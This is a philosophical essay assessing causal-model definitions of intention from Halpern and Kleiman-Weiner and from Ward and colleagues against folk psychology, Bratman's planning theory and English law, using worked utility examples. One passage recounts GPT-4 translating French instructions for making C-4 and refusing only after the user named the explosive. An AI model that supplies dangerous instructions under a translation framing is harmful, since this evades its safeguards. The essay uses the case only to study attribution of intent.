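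Desire is also the first condition in the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's definition of intention, which *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies to programs that learn from rewards. On this definition, someone acts with the intention of bringing about X if she wants X, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The last condition matters because people want many things that play no part in what they are doing. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues saw a similar gap in earlier computational models, which could infer beliefs and desires from rational behaviour but did not represent intentions. The counterfactual test is meant to pick out the desires that led the agent to act.

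Louis's two plots differ only in his utilities, and the verdict on Sibella's death changes with them, as it should if utilities stand for desires.

In the second plot, neither death passes the test alone, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let us guarantee both. When utilities add up, as they do here, a set of results passes exactly when the results outside it are together worth no more than the disutility of acting. The risk of jail has a disutility of 20 for Louis, less than the 50 that either death is worth to him. Some desires are too weak to count by this rule. If Rufus's death were worth 100 and Sibella's only 10, hers would be a welcome side benefit that he did not intend.

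The same rule handles Ward and colleagues' example of a woman who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs her 5, so no single benefit would be enough to make her donate. If she were guaranteed one benefit whether or not she donated, she would still donate to get the other two, which are worth 8. If she were guaranteed two, donating would add only 4, so she wouldn't donate. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three. She doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which also comes with the donation, because no set of guaranteed outcomes needs to include it to stop her donating.

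Ashton finds the same difficulty in the case of an aircraft owner with two insurance policies, and suggests instead grouping events that have the same causes and utilities of the same sign. This would be simpler, but Louis would then intend Sibella's death even if it was worth only 10 to him, so the definition would no longer distinguish what he wanted from what moved him to act.

### Means the agent dislikes

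People also intend things they would rather avoid. Ashton uses an example from the legal literature in which a patient has a tooth pulled. The extraction hurts, but the patient goes to prevent future toothache. Suppose freedom from toothache is worth 100 to the patient, losing the tooth −10 and the pain −30. Going to the dentist is then worth 60, and staying at home is worth 0.

If the tooth were going to come out anyway, with the usual pain and relief, staying at home would also be worth 60. So the patient intends the extraction, even though the extraction itself has negative utility. If only the pain were guaranteed, staying at home would be worth −30, so the patient doesn't intend the pain. Ashton also treats the pain as a side effect, which the patient intends only obliquely.

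This would count against the formulas if people could intend only what they liked. Ashton concludes from the legal sources that a directly intended result needn't be desirable, though the agent must aim for it. In one English case, the judge described intent as a decision to bring about the offence, "no matter whether the accused desired that consequence of his act or not". But Ward and colleagues cite Ashton for the claim that direct intent requires the agent to desire the outcome.

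The disagreement is mostly about the word "desire". The patient doesn't want to lose a tooth for its own sake, but if asked whether he wanted it out, he would say yes. Utilities represent what he wants for its own sake, and the formulas define what he wants as a means in terms of his utilities and his causal model. The folk concept separates desire from belief in much the same way, since he desires an end to the toothache and believes that having the tooth out will achieve it.

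### Wanting one thing rather than another

The reference set causes more problems. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man choosing between two jobs that each pay $1,000. The first would impress his girlfriend and the second would please his parents. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3, pleasing his parents 2, and the effort of working −1. The first job is worth 5 + 3 − 1 = 7, the second 6, and no job 0. He takes the first job.

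To find out what he intends, we fix some of the results of the first job and see whether the alternative becomes worth at least 7.

| What we fix | No job is then worth | The second job is then worth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6 |
| The wage | 5 | 6 |
| Impressing his girlfriend | 3 | 9 |
| Both | 8 | 9 |

If we compare the first job with having no job, we have to fix both the wage and his girlfriend's reaction, so he counts as intending to earn the money and to impress her. If we compare it with the second job, fixing her reaction is enough, so he no longer counts as intending to earn the money. This is still true if we put both alternatives in the reference set, because fixing her reaction still makes the second job worth 9.

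His desire for the money is the same throughout, and it is his strongest. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner explain that if he was expected to take the second job, we treat the wage as given. Ordinary explanations often work this way. "For the money" is a good answer to why he got a job, but a poor one to why he chose this job over another that paid the same. But if somebody asks whether he meant to earn $1,000, I expect most people would say yes without asking what else he could have done.

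Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't always accept the contrastive answer themselves. Their philanthropist, Daniel, can fund a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics or another that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him and either programme has an overhead of 1, so the first is worth 8 and the second 6. He chooses the first. If we compare it with both alternatives, the other programme and doing nothing, holding the number of schools at 5 makes the second programme worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, more than the first. The schools alone therefore pass the test, so Daniel intends to support schools but not clinics.

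Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call this result problematic and compare the first programme only with doing nothing. Fixing the schools then gives 5, fixing the clinics gives 4, and fixing both gives 9, so Daniel intends to support both, as people would surely say. But the second programme supports more clinics, so the clinics are no reason to prefer the first, just as the wage is no reason to prefer the first job. The two cases have the same form, and in each they choose the comparison that gives the intuitive answer.

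They anticipate the complaint that this is ad hoc, and reply that people often compare an action with doing nothing or with what everyone expects, and that the set of all alternatives may be too large to check. Sometimes the reference set should also include what society regards as the moral choice. In their example, someone can save George, or save Tom and Jim but ruin his own new shoes. Each life is worth 10 to him, the shoes are worth 10.5, and saving anyone subtracts 1. Saving George is worth 9 and saving Tom and Jim is worth 8.5, so he saves George. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intends only to save George. If it also contains saving Tom and Jim, he also intends to keep his shoes dry, which is what most of us would want to point out about him.

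These are reasonable ways to choose a comparison, but none follows from the agent's desires. Any test of whether an alternative would have served the agent equally well has this problem, because it needs an alternative to compare. Ward and colleagues keep the reference set to supply one.

### Results that are good enough

The 2018 definition counts only the best possible value of a variable as intended. Ashton calls this "quite extreme" because a good outcome may be enough. Suppose the cancer surgeon's operation has a 30% chance of a cure, worth 100 to her, and a 30% chance of a ten-year remission, worth 80. Otherwise the patient dies, as he certainly would without the operation. As before, operating lowers her utility by 10. If the patient gets the remission, the definition implies that she did not intend it, because a cure would have been better. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply only in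 part, suggesting that all reasonably good outcomes might count if we spoke of hopes instead.

The clause can also select a result that the agent has no influence over. Ward and colleagues imagine a program that recommends videos and is rewarded when people watch. The program gets the most reward when a viewer falls asleep with the app running, although it can't make this happen. By the 2018 definition, the program intends people to "watch" only by falling asleep with the app running.

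The Ward definition has no such clause, and it gives a better answer for the surgeon. Operating is worth 30 + 24 − 10 = 44. Not operating is worth 30 if we fix the result only where the patient would be cured, and 24 if we fix it only where he would get a remission. It is worth more than operating only if we fix the result in both cases, which gives 54. Under this definition, she therefore intentionally causes whichever of the two good results occurs.

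This doesn't work for every good-enough result. Suppose the chance of a remission is only 5%, so that operating is worth 30 + 4 − 10 = 24. If the model has a single setting for all the cures, fixing the result there gives 30, which is enough, so the remission isn't needed. Now divide the cures among three equally likely settings, each contributing 10. Fixing the result in two of them and in the remission setting gives exactly 24, so all three are needed. By this definition, the surgeon now intentionally causes the remission too, although nothing about her has changed.

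So the worst of this fault comes from the 2018 formula, but utilities themselves leave something out. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* discusses Duff's alternative criterion, on which an agent intends those effects without which she would consider her action a failure. The surgeon wouldn't consider the operation a failure if her patient lived another ten years. A utility function ranks this outcome below a cure and above death, but doesn't specify which outcomes count as failures. The modeller can specify this by adding a variable for whether the patient lives at least ten years, but must already know what the surgeon would settle for.

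### When the means is also an end

A student studies to get good grades, which will get her a job. She assigns a utility of 10 to the grades, 10 to the job and −1 to studying, so her total utility if she studies is 19. We would like to say that she intends both results, but by the 2018 definition she does not intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit Sander Beckers with pointing this out.

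If we fix the job alone, not studying is worth 10. If we fix the grades, the job follows from them, so not studying is worth 20. The grades therefore pass the test on their own, and the minimality condition excludes the job from any set that contains them. The aircraft owner's payout didn't have this problem because guaranteeing it was enough by itself to make him go shopping. Guaranteeing the job isn't enough to make the student stop studying, because she also values the grades, which are her means of getting the job.

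Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give the student. If we fix both her accomplishment and the job, not studying is worth 20, and fixing only one of them would not be enough. She then intends to get the job as well as the grades. But this works only if nearly all the value of the grades moves to the new variable. If the grades keep more than 1 of their original 10, not studying is worth less than 19 when accomplishment and the job are fixed, and she no longer intends to get the job. A student who simply likes having good grades would therefore still not count as intending to get the job.

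This fault comes from how the 2018 formula represents desire. In Ward and colleagues' models, utilities are also variables, and their definition allows us to fix one. We can fix the utility the student gets from her grades, without fixing the grades, and fix the job as well. Not studying is then worth 20, both fixes are needed, and the job counts as intended. This works only if the modeller gives the grades and the job separate utility variables. With one variable for her total utility, the job again doesn't count as intended.

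### Utilities for worlds that can't happen

The definitions need utilities for worlds that the agent's own causal model rules out, such as one where the student gets the job without the grades. Ashton doubts that we can always supply them. The aircraft owner's payout counts as intended only if he would value it without an explosion, and Ashton asks whether a utility function that includes this value implicitly contains causal information.

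I think the ordinary concept of desire fairly clearly supports giving the full utility of 100 to the world where the owner receives the money and keeps his aircraft. People often wish for an end without the means, and he would presumably be delighted with that outcome. A utility of 0 wouldn't mean he wanted the money any less, and it would mix belief with desire by putting his knowledge of how insurers behave into the utility function, when it belongs in the causal equations.

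The right utilities are harder to find when we have only the agent's choices to go on. Two owners might both plant bombs, though one would value a payout for an intact aircraft at 100 and the other at 0. As long as insurers pay only for destroyed aircraft, both will make the same choices, but under the definition they have different intentions. To distinguish them, we would have to ask them or offer them the money while their aircraft are intact.

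Ashton thinks influence diagrams treat utility more naturally because they have separate utility nodes. If the node for the owner's enjoyment of the money depends only on the payout, the money is worth 100 to him however he comes by it. The modeller can still bring the problem back by drawing an arrow from the explosion to that node, but the arrow makes the assumption visible. Under any notation, a test that guarantees a result while removing the action needs a utility for that result without its usual cause.

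## Do subjective causal models capture belief?

Of the components of intention, the formulas capture belief best. The woman who waters her plants twice a day to make them grow faster must believe that watering has this effect. A structural causal model represents this belief as an equation in which growth depends on watering, together with the probabilities she gives to that equation and to the settings in which watering leads to growth. Compagno (2024) makes the same connection in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, where someone turns on a stove in order to boil water only if she believes that this will make the water boil.

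The counterfactual test uses the agent's probabilities, not the real chances, to calculate every expected utility. Cases where the agent is wrong about the world show most clearly whether this matches the ordinary concept.

### Mistaken agents

Suppose that a business rival of the aircraft owner is on board under a false name. The owner would be delighted to see him dead, and the bomb kills him. But in every setting the owner considers possible, his rival is safe at home whether or not he plants the bomb. Fixing the rival's fate therefore changes nothing, and the minimality condition excludes it from what the owner intends. He wanted this death and caused it, but he didn't plant the bomb in order to bring it about, because he had no idea that it would. (The same goes for a nephew who runs over a pedestrian without realising that it is the uncle he wants to kill.)

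A false belief can also give someone an intention that he could never carry out. Ashton imagines that the police have sold the owner a fake bomb that cannot explode. Suppose the owner believes it has a 0.5 probability of exploding. With the utilities used earlier (100 for the payout, −50 for the deaths and 1 for shopping), planting it is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25 to him. If we fix the payout at whatever he expects planting the bomb to produce, shopping is worth 0.5 × 100 + 1 = 51. He would then prefer shopping, so he intends to collect the insurance, exactly as he would with a real bomb. English law reaches a similar result, since under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 people can intend impossible things that they believe are possible.

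The Ward definition handles the fake bomb less directly, because it attributes intentions one setting at a time. The owner intentionally causes the payout in the settings where the bomb explodes, but it doesn't explode in the actual setting. To say that he intended the payout, we have to look at settings he thought possible but that didn't occur. Ward and colleagues still say their definition meets Ashton's requirement that intent should not depend on success, because the definition depends on the agent's model and not on reality.

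English law has not always judged intention by the agent's own beliefs. Under a 1961 decision, a person intended any natural consequence of his action that a reasonable person would have foreseen. The law soon abandoned this test. Ashton reports the criticism that it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter.

What a reasonable person would have foreseen matters more for blame than for intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let us assess blameworthiness using the probabilities the agent should have had instead of his own. A driver who has had several beers may sincerely think an accident unlikely. A doctor may think a drug harmless because he was too lazy to read the warning about patients with heart conditions. Both can be blameworthy under the probabilities they should have had, even though neither intended harm.

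### How confident must the agent be?

The folk concept requires the agent to believe that the act leads to the outcome, but Malle states this requirement without specifying how sure the agent has to be. The formulas require very little confidence. An example is the assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss. Let p be the probability he gives to hitting, v the value he puts on his victim's death, and c how bad taking the shot is for him. Shooting is then worth pv − c, and going home is worth 0. If we hold the victim's death fixed in the settings where the shot would have killed him, going home is worth pv.

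The guarantee test asks whether

pv − c ≤ pv

which is true for any p, as long as shooting has some cost. The odds affect only whether pv is greater than c, and so whether he bothers to shoot at all. With p = 0.01, v = 1,000 and c = 1, shooting is worth 9, and going home with the death fixed is worth 10. He intends the death, despite the 99% chance that he will miss.

This also makes the formulas less unrealistic than they look. Ordinary people don't have a probability for every setting, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that agents in general don't "have" complete probability measures. But for someone with a single aim, the exact probability doesn't matter as long as he thinks the action is worth trying. It matters more for someone with several aims, because we then have to work out which of those aims would be enough to make him act.

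Other theorists require more confidence. In Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's influential 1990 logic of intention, the agent must have a plan that he believes will bring the result about. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest reading this belief as a high probability, which would mean that the assassin doesn't intend to kill anyone. Their remark that a lottery player "hopes" to win likewise suggests that she doesn't intend to. However, it is natural to say that she bought the ticket in order to win, and that the assassin fired in order to kill. If intending an outcome is acting in order to bring it about, the formulas need no probability threshold, even if people prefer a weaker word than "intend" when the odds are long.

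The definitions still require the agent to think that he might make a difference. Ashton gives the example of a football spectator, who can't intend his team to win unless he believes that something he can do would affect the result. Suppose he thinks that wearing his lucky scarf raises their chances from 0.5 to 0.6. A win is worth 10 to him, and the discomfort of wearing a scarf on a hot day is worth −0.5. Wearing it is then worth 5.5 and leaving it off is worth 5, but leaving it off would be worth 6 if the team's result were going to be the same as with the scarf. By the formula, he wears it with the intention of making his team win. That seems to describe his intention correctly, even though his belief is silly.

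### A cause in the agent's own model

Ward and colleagues prove this requirement as a theorem. If an agent intentionally causes an outcome in some setting, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model. Roughly, a decision is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred and the outcome would not have occurred had the agent decided differently. When comparing the two cases, we may hold other variables at their actual values.

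The proof depends on the minimality condition. Suppose the outcome is the only variable we need to fix. If the alternative policy would have led to the same outcome in some setting, fixing the outcome there would change nothing, so the minimality condition would have removed that setting. The alternative must therefore lead to a different outcome in every setting that remains, which makes the agent's decision a cause of the outcome. The condition also removes any setting to which the agent assigns zero probability, because fixing a variable there doesn't affect the expected utility.

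Ward and colleagues derive the corollary that an agent doesn't intentionally cause an outcome in a given setting if the outcome would be the same there whatever policy the agent followed. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* adopts this result too. But an example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss, shows that the result is slightly too strong.

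Jones poisons Smith. If he hadn't, a man called Black would have given him a gun and persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. In one version of the case, Jones knows all this and is certain that Black would succeed. Suppose Jones assigns a utility of 100 to Smith's death, −1 to poisoning and, because he dislikes guns, −10 to shooting. Poisoning Smith then has a utility of 99. We now suppose that he doesn't poison Smith, but keep other things as they would have been if he had.

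| What we fix | Not poisoning is then worth | At least 99? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 − 10 = 90 | No |
| Smith's death | 100 − 10 = 90 | No |
| Jones not shooting | 0 | No |
| Both | 100 | Yes |

Smith's death belongs to a minimal set that passes, so under both definitions Jones intends it, even though he is certain that Smith would have died anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also conclude that he intends to kill Smith, but the corollary implies that he doesn't intentionally cause the death. The case doesn't refute the theorem itself, because we may hold fixed that Jones didn't shoot. Smith would then have lived without the poison, so the poisoning is an actual cause of his death. The argument for the corollary leaves out the possibility of holding other variables fixed.

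The formula gives the right answer here partly by luck. If Jones didn't mind guns and shooting also lowered his utility by only 1, poisoning and not poisoning would both be worth 99. The formula would then imply that he does not intend to affect anything by poisoning Smith. Yet he would still believe that the poison will kill Smith, which is the belief the folk concept requires. The formulas rely on the agent believing that the result depends on the act. People who think an act will lead to a result usually believe this too, but the formulas can go wrong in the unusual cases where they don't.

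### The viewer who falls asleep

The theorem concerns the Ward definition. Ward and colleagues claim that the 2018 definition, by contrast, allows agents to intend results they know they can't influence. In their example, the video-recommending program supposedly intends, by the 2018 definition, the viewer to watch only by falling asleep.

Whether this follows depends on how we describe the outcome. In their own model, the variable for watching has two values, "watches" and "doesn't watch". The best value is "watches", so the program intends the viewer to watch. The 2018 definition doesn't restrict this intention to particular settings, so it applies whether the viewer is awake or asleep, even though the program can't make any difference when the viewer is asleep. This isn't obviously a mistake. If the assassin's victim dies of a heart attack a moment before the shot, the assassin still intended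 his death.

The charge does hold if we treat sleep as a separate value of the same variable. Suppose the program gets 2 if the viewer sleeps with the app on, 1 if the viewer watches awake and 0 otherwise. One viewer in ten falls asleep whatever the program does. Of those who stay awake, all will watch an addictive video, but only half will watch a comedy. Showing the addictive video is therefore worth 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, and showing the comedy is worth 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65. If viewers behaved as they do when shown the addictive video, the comedy would also be worth 1.1, so the program intends to affect their behaviour. Sleep is the behaviour that gives the program the most, so by the 2018 definition the program intends the viewer to fall asleep. It doesn't intend the viewer to watch awake, even though its choice of video affects whether viewers watch and not whether they sleep.

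A modeller could avoid this by using one variable for sleep and another for watching. Fixing the sleep variable would then change nothing, so the program wouldn't intend to affect it. But the problem can also arise with a natural choice of variables. Suppose a surgeon knows that 1% of her patients have been misdiagnosed and will have full health whether or not she operates. The others will die without the operation, and half of them will get a ten-year remission with it. She values full health at 100, a remission at 80, and operating itself at −10. Operating is therefore worth 1 + 39.6 − 10 = 30.6. Not operating is worth 1, or 40.6 if we fix the patient's condition to what it would be with the operation. So she intends to affect the patient's condition, and the best value it might take is full health. The 2018 definition implies that she intends full health, which she knows her operation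 can't produce, and that she doesn't intend the remission.

Ward and colleagues are therefore right that the 2018 definition has a fault, although their example shows it only if an extra value is added. The definition requires the agent to believe that its action affects the variable, but only that the particular value might occur, which is weaker than the folk requirement. A simple repair would be to consider only values that the agent thinks its action might produce in a setting where some alternative would not. The surgeon would then intend the remission, and the program would intend the viewer to watch awake.

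### One event or two?

So far we have assumed that we know which variables the agent's model contains. That assumption is harder to defend when two events happen very close together, like the collision and the man's death in the loop version of the trolley problem.

In the first of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's two models, the collision causes both the man's death and the trolley's stopping before it reaches the five. If saving the five is worth 5, the man's death −1 and throwing the switch −0.1, then diverting the trolley is worth 3.9. If the agent does nothing and we fix only the collision, the man dies and the five live, which is worth 4, so the collision passes the test. If we fix only the death instead, all six die, which is worth −1, so the death fails.

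The second model leaves out the collision, and the man's death itself stops the trolley. Holding the death fixed now saves the five even if the agent does nothing, so doing nothing is worth 4. The agent therefore intends to kill him in this model, even though what happens on the tracks and what the agent wants are the same as before.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose choosing the model that matches what the agent can imagine. The choice of variables then depends on the agent's own concepts, which fits a subjective account of intention. Compagno likewise holds that an observer can understand someone's intention only by using the same causal model as the agent.

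Finding out which model that is can be difficult, as Ward and colleagues found when testing GPT-4. It translated a French text with instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Since fixing the user's knowledge changed its behaviour, their behavioural test implies that it had intended to give him that knowledge. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it didn't intend him to learn how to make an explosive. Or it may have known all along, and the new wording may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm. The change in behaviour fits both explanations, so it doesn't show whether the cause was GPT-4's beliefs or its goals.

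Even if we know the agent's concepts, relying on them may not give a satisfactory verdict. Philosophers call this the *problem of closeness*. In 1967, Philippa Foot described a party of cave explorers trapped behind a fat man stuck in the exit. They could blow him out with dynamite. She thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they intended only to blow him to pieces, not to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's answer handles this excuse well, since nobody can seriously imagine a man surviving in pieces. It handles the loop case less well. People sometimes survive being hit by trains, and most of us can imagine it. An agent who can imagine it would then intend only the collision, while a less imaginative agent who did the same thing for the same reason would intend to kill. It is hard to believe that the two agents' intentions differed.

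Another case of closeness depends less on what the agent can imagine. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that a bomber who attacks civilians to make the enemy surrender strictly needs them only to seem dead until the war is over. The bomber can imagine this, so his model needs separate variables for being dead and seeming dead. But he presumably believes that they will seem dead *because* they are dead. If surrender is worth 100 to him, the deaths −50 and the raid −1, bombing is worth 49. If the deaths were fixed, staying at home would be worth 50, since the enemy would still see the dead and surrender. So he intends the deaths as a means, even though the model separates them from their appearance.

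The direction of the arrows therefore matters as well as the number of variables. The bomber's plan works through the deaths, whereas the trolley would stop even if the man survived the collision. This seems to be a real difference, and an agent's causal beliefs can represent it. But it doesn't settle whether hitting a man with a trolley, while certain that he will die, is close enough to killing him to count as intending his death. Some philosophers accept that it isn't. Others think that intending a means includes intending whatever is sufficiently close to it, but then they have to explain what makes something close enough.

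The lay judgments that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite can't decide between the two models of the loop. John Mikhail reports that people typically consider it less permissible to divert the trolley in the loop version than in the ordinary one. This fits both models equally well, because the agent intends to kill the man in one and to hit him in the other, and he intends neither in the ordinary version. To separate the models, researchers would have to ask people directly whether the agent intended the man's death, and compare their answers with what they say about the collision. They could also vary whether the agent has ever heard of anyone surviving such a collision, while keeping him certain that this man will die. If Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner are right about whose concepts matter, people should be less willing to say that the agent intended the death if he has heard of a survivor.

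## Is preferring a policy the same as having an intention?

Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, use an example to introduce the difference between wanting to do something and intending to do it. Brian talks to his friends and writes in his diary about asking Lisa to marry him, and Lisa wonders whether he has decided to propose or only wishes to. Brian might like the idea of marrying Lisa just as much, and rate his chances just as highly, whether or not he has decided. The causal-model definitions use only what an agent likes, what it believes and which action or policy it prefers, so they may have no way to represent his decision.

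### How people tell an intention from a desire

Malle and Knobe propose that people look for three marks of an intention. It is about the agent's own action, it comes out of reasoning, and it involves commitment. They tested each mark by looking at which verbs people use, counting "intend", "plan" and "decide" as intention verbs and "want", "wish" and "hope" as desire verbs. (Some of their questionnaires also included "need" as a desire verb.)

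In a sample of nearly 400 sentences from American newspapers and magazines, the words after an intention verb referred to the agent 98% of the time, compared with 63% for desire verbs. In a separate task, 109 students filled in missing verbs. When a speaker said, "I am serious: I ___ you to be back by midnight!", 94% chose a desire verb. Without the word "you", the sentence was about the speaker's own return, and 82% chose an intention verb. The speaker sounds equally determined in both sentences, so the students were not simply treating an intention as a strong desire.

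Malle and Knobe tested the role of reasoning by asking 206 students to choose the missing verb in a sentence about Carl, who "___ to make a large charity donation". When the donation was the conclusion of a line of thought (he would like his relatives to see that he is generous, *so* he ___ to donate), 97% chose an intention verb. When the sentence went on to say that he didn't know much about charities, which suggests he was still deliberating, only 43% did. For a similar pair of sentences about a woman buying risky shares, the figures were 89% and 30%.

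By commitment, Malle and Knobe mean that the agent has made up her mind, and not that she has promised anybody anything. Someone in a restaurant hesitates between a hamburger and a slice of pizza, then settles on the hamburger. When the waiter arrives, she orders it without deliberating all over again. Other people can't observe this directly, so they look for signs such as early investments, opportunities she has turned down, and public announcements that would embarrass her if she backed out. Students completed three sentences about a woman moving to Europe:

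| What the sentence added | Chose an intention verb |
|---|---|
| She has already given notice | 84% |
| She will move next year | 41% |
| She will move some day, and it has been her childhood dream | 15% |

These sentences differ in more than commitment. "Some day" and "childhood dream" strongly suggest the word "hopes", which 55% of the students chose. Choosing a verb for a sentence also isn't quite the same as judging what is in somebody's mind. But the differences are large and all go in the predicted direction, so we can reasonably conclude that people expect an intention to involve a settled decision.

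The 2018 definition of an intended action captures some of this. It has the right content, since it concerns what the agent herself does, and it makes the intention depend on beliefs and desires, as reasoning would. However, it doesn't require the agent to have reasoned. Malle and Knobe contrast a craving for chocolate, which rests on no reasoning, with an intention to go to the corner shop, which usually rests on thoughts about what one needs and what the shop sells. Someone who absent-mindedly eats the chocolate in front of her can satisfy the formula as easily as someone who planned a trip to buy it, because the formula requires only that no alternative had a higher expected utility.

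Commitment is harder to find in the formulas. To identify what they leave out, we need to know how a commitment affects an agent between deciding and acting.

### What a decision does before anyone acts on it

The most influential account comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He noticed that philosophers had concentrated on the intention with which someone acts and neglected intentions for the future. Suppose Nora decides in March to walk to a mountain hut in July. On Bratman's account, her intention differs in four ways from a desire to go.

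- It settles the question. Nora stops weighing the hut against other holidays and treats the matter as decided.
- It resists reconsideration. She could change her mind, but she doesn't reopen the question every time she sees an advertisement for a beach.
- It prompts reasoning about means. She now has to work out how to get there, when to book and whether her boots will last. Somebody who merely wanted to go could leave all this alone.
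- It must be consistent with her other intentions and her beliefs. If she accepts an invitation to a wedding on the same weekend, knowing that she can't do both, she has made a mistake.

Desires have no such consistency requirement. Malle and Knobe give the example of a person who wants both to attend a talk and to go running at 3 p.m. Nobody would call her irrational for having both desires, but she would be making some sort of error if she intended to do both.

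Bratman explains these features by the limits of human reasoning. People have little time to think, often have to act when they can't think clearly, and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Settling some questions in advance lets them act and coordinate despite these limits. Nora's friends can arrange to meet her at the hut, and she can buy a train ticket in April without reconsidering whether the holiday is a good idea.

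The formal theory of Cohen and Levesque, *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), takes up the part of this account that concerns persistence. It defines an intention as a kind of *persistent goal*. An agent has a persistent goal of making something true if

- it has the goal that this will be true later,
- it believes that this is not true now, and
- it will not give up the goal until it believes either that it has succeeded or that success is impossible.

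An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done it, believing just beforehand that it is about to do it. To intend a result, the agent must have a persistent goal of having done something that achieves the result, and at least an initial plan for doing so. Ashton explains that a further clause rules out calling a result intentional if the agent's actions happened to produce it in a way the agent didn't want.

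Taken literally, the third condition makes Nora fanatical. If she was going to the hut only to see her friends and they all fall ill, she must keep the goal anyway, because she could still reach the hut. Cohen and Levesque therefore also define a weaker version, in which a goal depends on another condition and the agent may drop the goal if they stop believing that the condition holds. Nora can then intend to go to the hut as long as she believes her friends will be there.

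### Intentions without a memory

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think Cohen and Levesque's definitions are complicated partly because they have to keep the agent committed to a plan over time. Their own definition avoids this complication by deriving intentions from the agent's current epistemic state. If the agent's probabilities or utilities change, the formula uses the new values, and the agent's earlier intentions don't affect the result.

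Treating an intention as a preference for a policy works badly when two options are equally good. Suppose that Nora likes two huts equally and can reach them equally easily, so her utilities and beliefs don't favour either one. She picks the northern hut, more or less arbitrarily, and starts looking up trains. She now intends to go there, but her utilities and probabilities need not have changed. Only her decision distinguishes the two huts until she has paid a deposit, which will make the northern one the better option for her.

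The formula for intended actions doesn't apply in March either, because it covers only actions that the agent has actually performed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call this part of their account retrospective. Their definition of intended outcomes is prospective, in that it doesn't depend on what happens afterwards, but it still concerns what the agent intends *by doing* a particular action, and in March Nora isn't yet walking anywhere.

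One possible solution is to let the agent choose a whole course of action at once. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say in a footnote that an agent might follow a strategy that determines a sequence of actions, and that this would not change their framework. Ward and colleagues use the same idea to answer Ashton, who lists commitment among the requirements for a definition of intent. According to Ashton, an agent can intend a future result of its future actions only if it is committed to those actions. Otherwise, an intention would be no different from a plan the agent has merely considered. Ward and colleagues reply that their definition meets this requirement because the agent chooses a policy, which commits it to future decisions.

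### Two walkers

The easiest way to see whether choosing a policy amounts to a commitment is to compare two agents who do the same things. Suppose both are walking to a hut three days away. Reaching the hut is worth 10, and each day of walking has a disutility of 1. On any morning, a walker can go home instead, which is worth 0 from then on.

Before setting out, Nora decided to walk all the way, and she doesn't reconsider. Owen has made no such decision, and each morning he works out whether it is worth going on. The rest of the walk is worth 10 − 3 = 7 on the first morning, 10 − 2 = 8 on the second, and 10 − 1 = 9 on the third, so he sets off every morning and reaches the hut at the same time as Nora.

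Both walkers follow the policy of walking every day, which is worth 7. If their arrival at the hut were guaranteed, staying at home would be worth 10, so under the Ward definition both intentionally cause their arrival. The behavioural test that Ward and colleagues applied to GPT-4 doesn't distinguish between them either, since both would stay at home if they were going to end up at the hut anyway.

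The verdicts about the hut rightly agree, because Owen sets off on the first morning in order to get there, just as Nora does. But Nora has also settled what she will do on the third day, while Owen can at most predict what he will do. If a friend asks him on the first evening whether he is going all the way, he might honestly answer, "Probably, but I'll decide in the morning." Remarks like this led Malle and Knobe's students to choose a desire verb.

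The difference would show if something unexpected happened. Suppose that on the second morning another walker suggests a detour through a valley that is worth 8.5 but would mean missing the hut. Owen compares 8.5 with 8 and takes the detour, while Nora says she is going to the hut and carries on. Or suppose that the last morning is cold and, for an hour or so, Owen doesn't much care about reaching the hut. He goes home, because the policy he preferred on the first day does not constrain him now.

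A defender of the formulas could add the suggested detour to the model. Nora's and Owen's policies would then differ, because she would refuse such suggestions and he would accept the good ones. But Nora's policy would no longer be optimal, since she gives up 0.5 whenever somebody suggests the valley. We could make it optimal by assigning her a disutility of 1 for stopping to reconsider. This is a reasonable description of why it makes sense for her to stick to her plan, and it resembles Bratman's own explanation. However, it gives her a different preference from Owen's, when the original difference was that she had decided and he had not. In the version where nobody suggests a detour and the weather stays fine, the formula still gives the same result for both.

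Ward and colleagues restrict their definition to models with a single decision and leave models with several decisions to future work. The agent's only decision in these models is which policy to choose, so it cannot abandon the policy later. In their reply to Ashton, they therefore assume commitment instead of explaining it. They acknowledge this limit, saying that they did not set out to define intentions for the future.

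The reply is more convincing for the programs it is meant to cover. Ashton suggests that an algorithm that has stopped learning and has a fixed policy is arguably committed to acting in a certain way. Its policy can't change, so the policy determines its later actions. But Nora's commitment is different, because she could change her mind and has reasons not to.

A policy also includes too much, because it specifies what the agent would do in every situation, including those it will never meet. People do sometimes have conditional intentions. Ashton describes an American carjacker who argued that he had not intended to kill anyone, because he would have killed the driver only if the driver had refused to hand over the keys. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, but the carjacker had at least formed that plan. Most people would presumably break into a stranger's cabin if they were freezing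 to death, but they don't currently intend to. Ashton sees a similar difficulty in his own definition of *ulterior intent*, the intent to do something later if a certain situation arises. Under the English law of attempts, he says, an algorithm whose policy included a crime in any circumstance would be committing a crime as soon as its owner switched it on.

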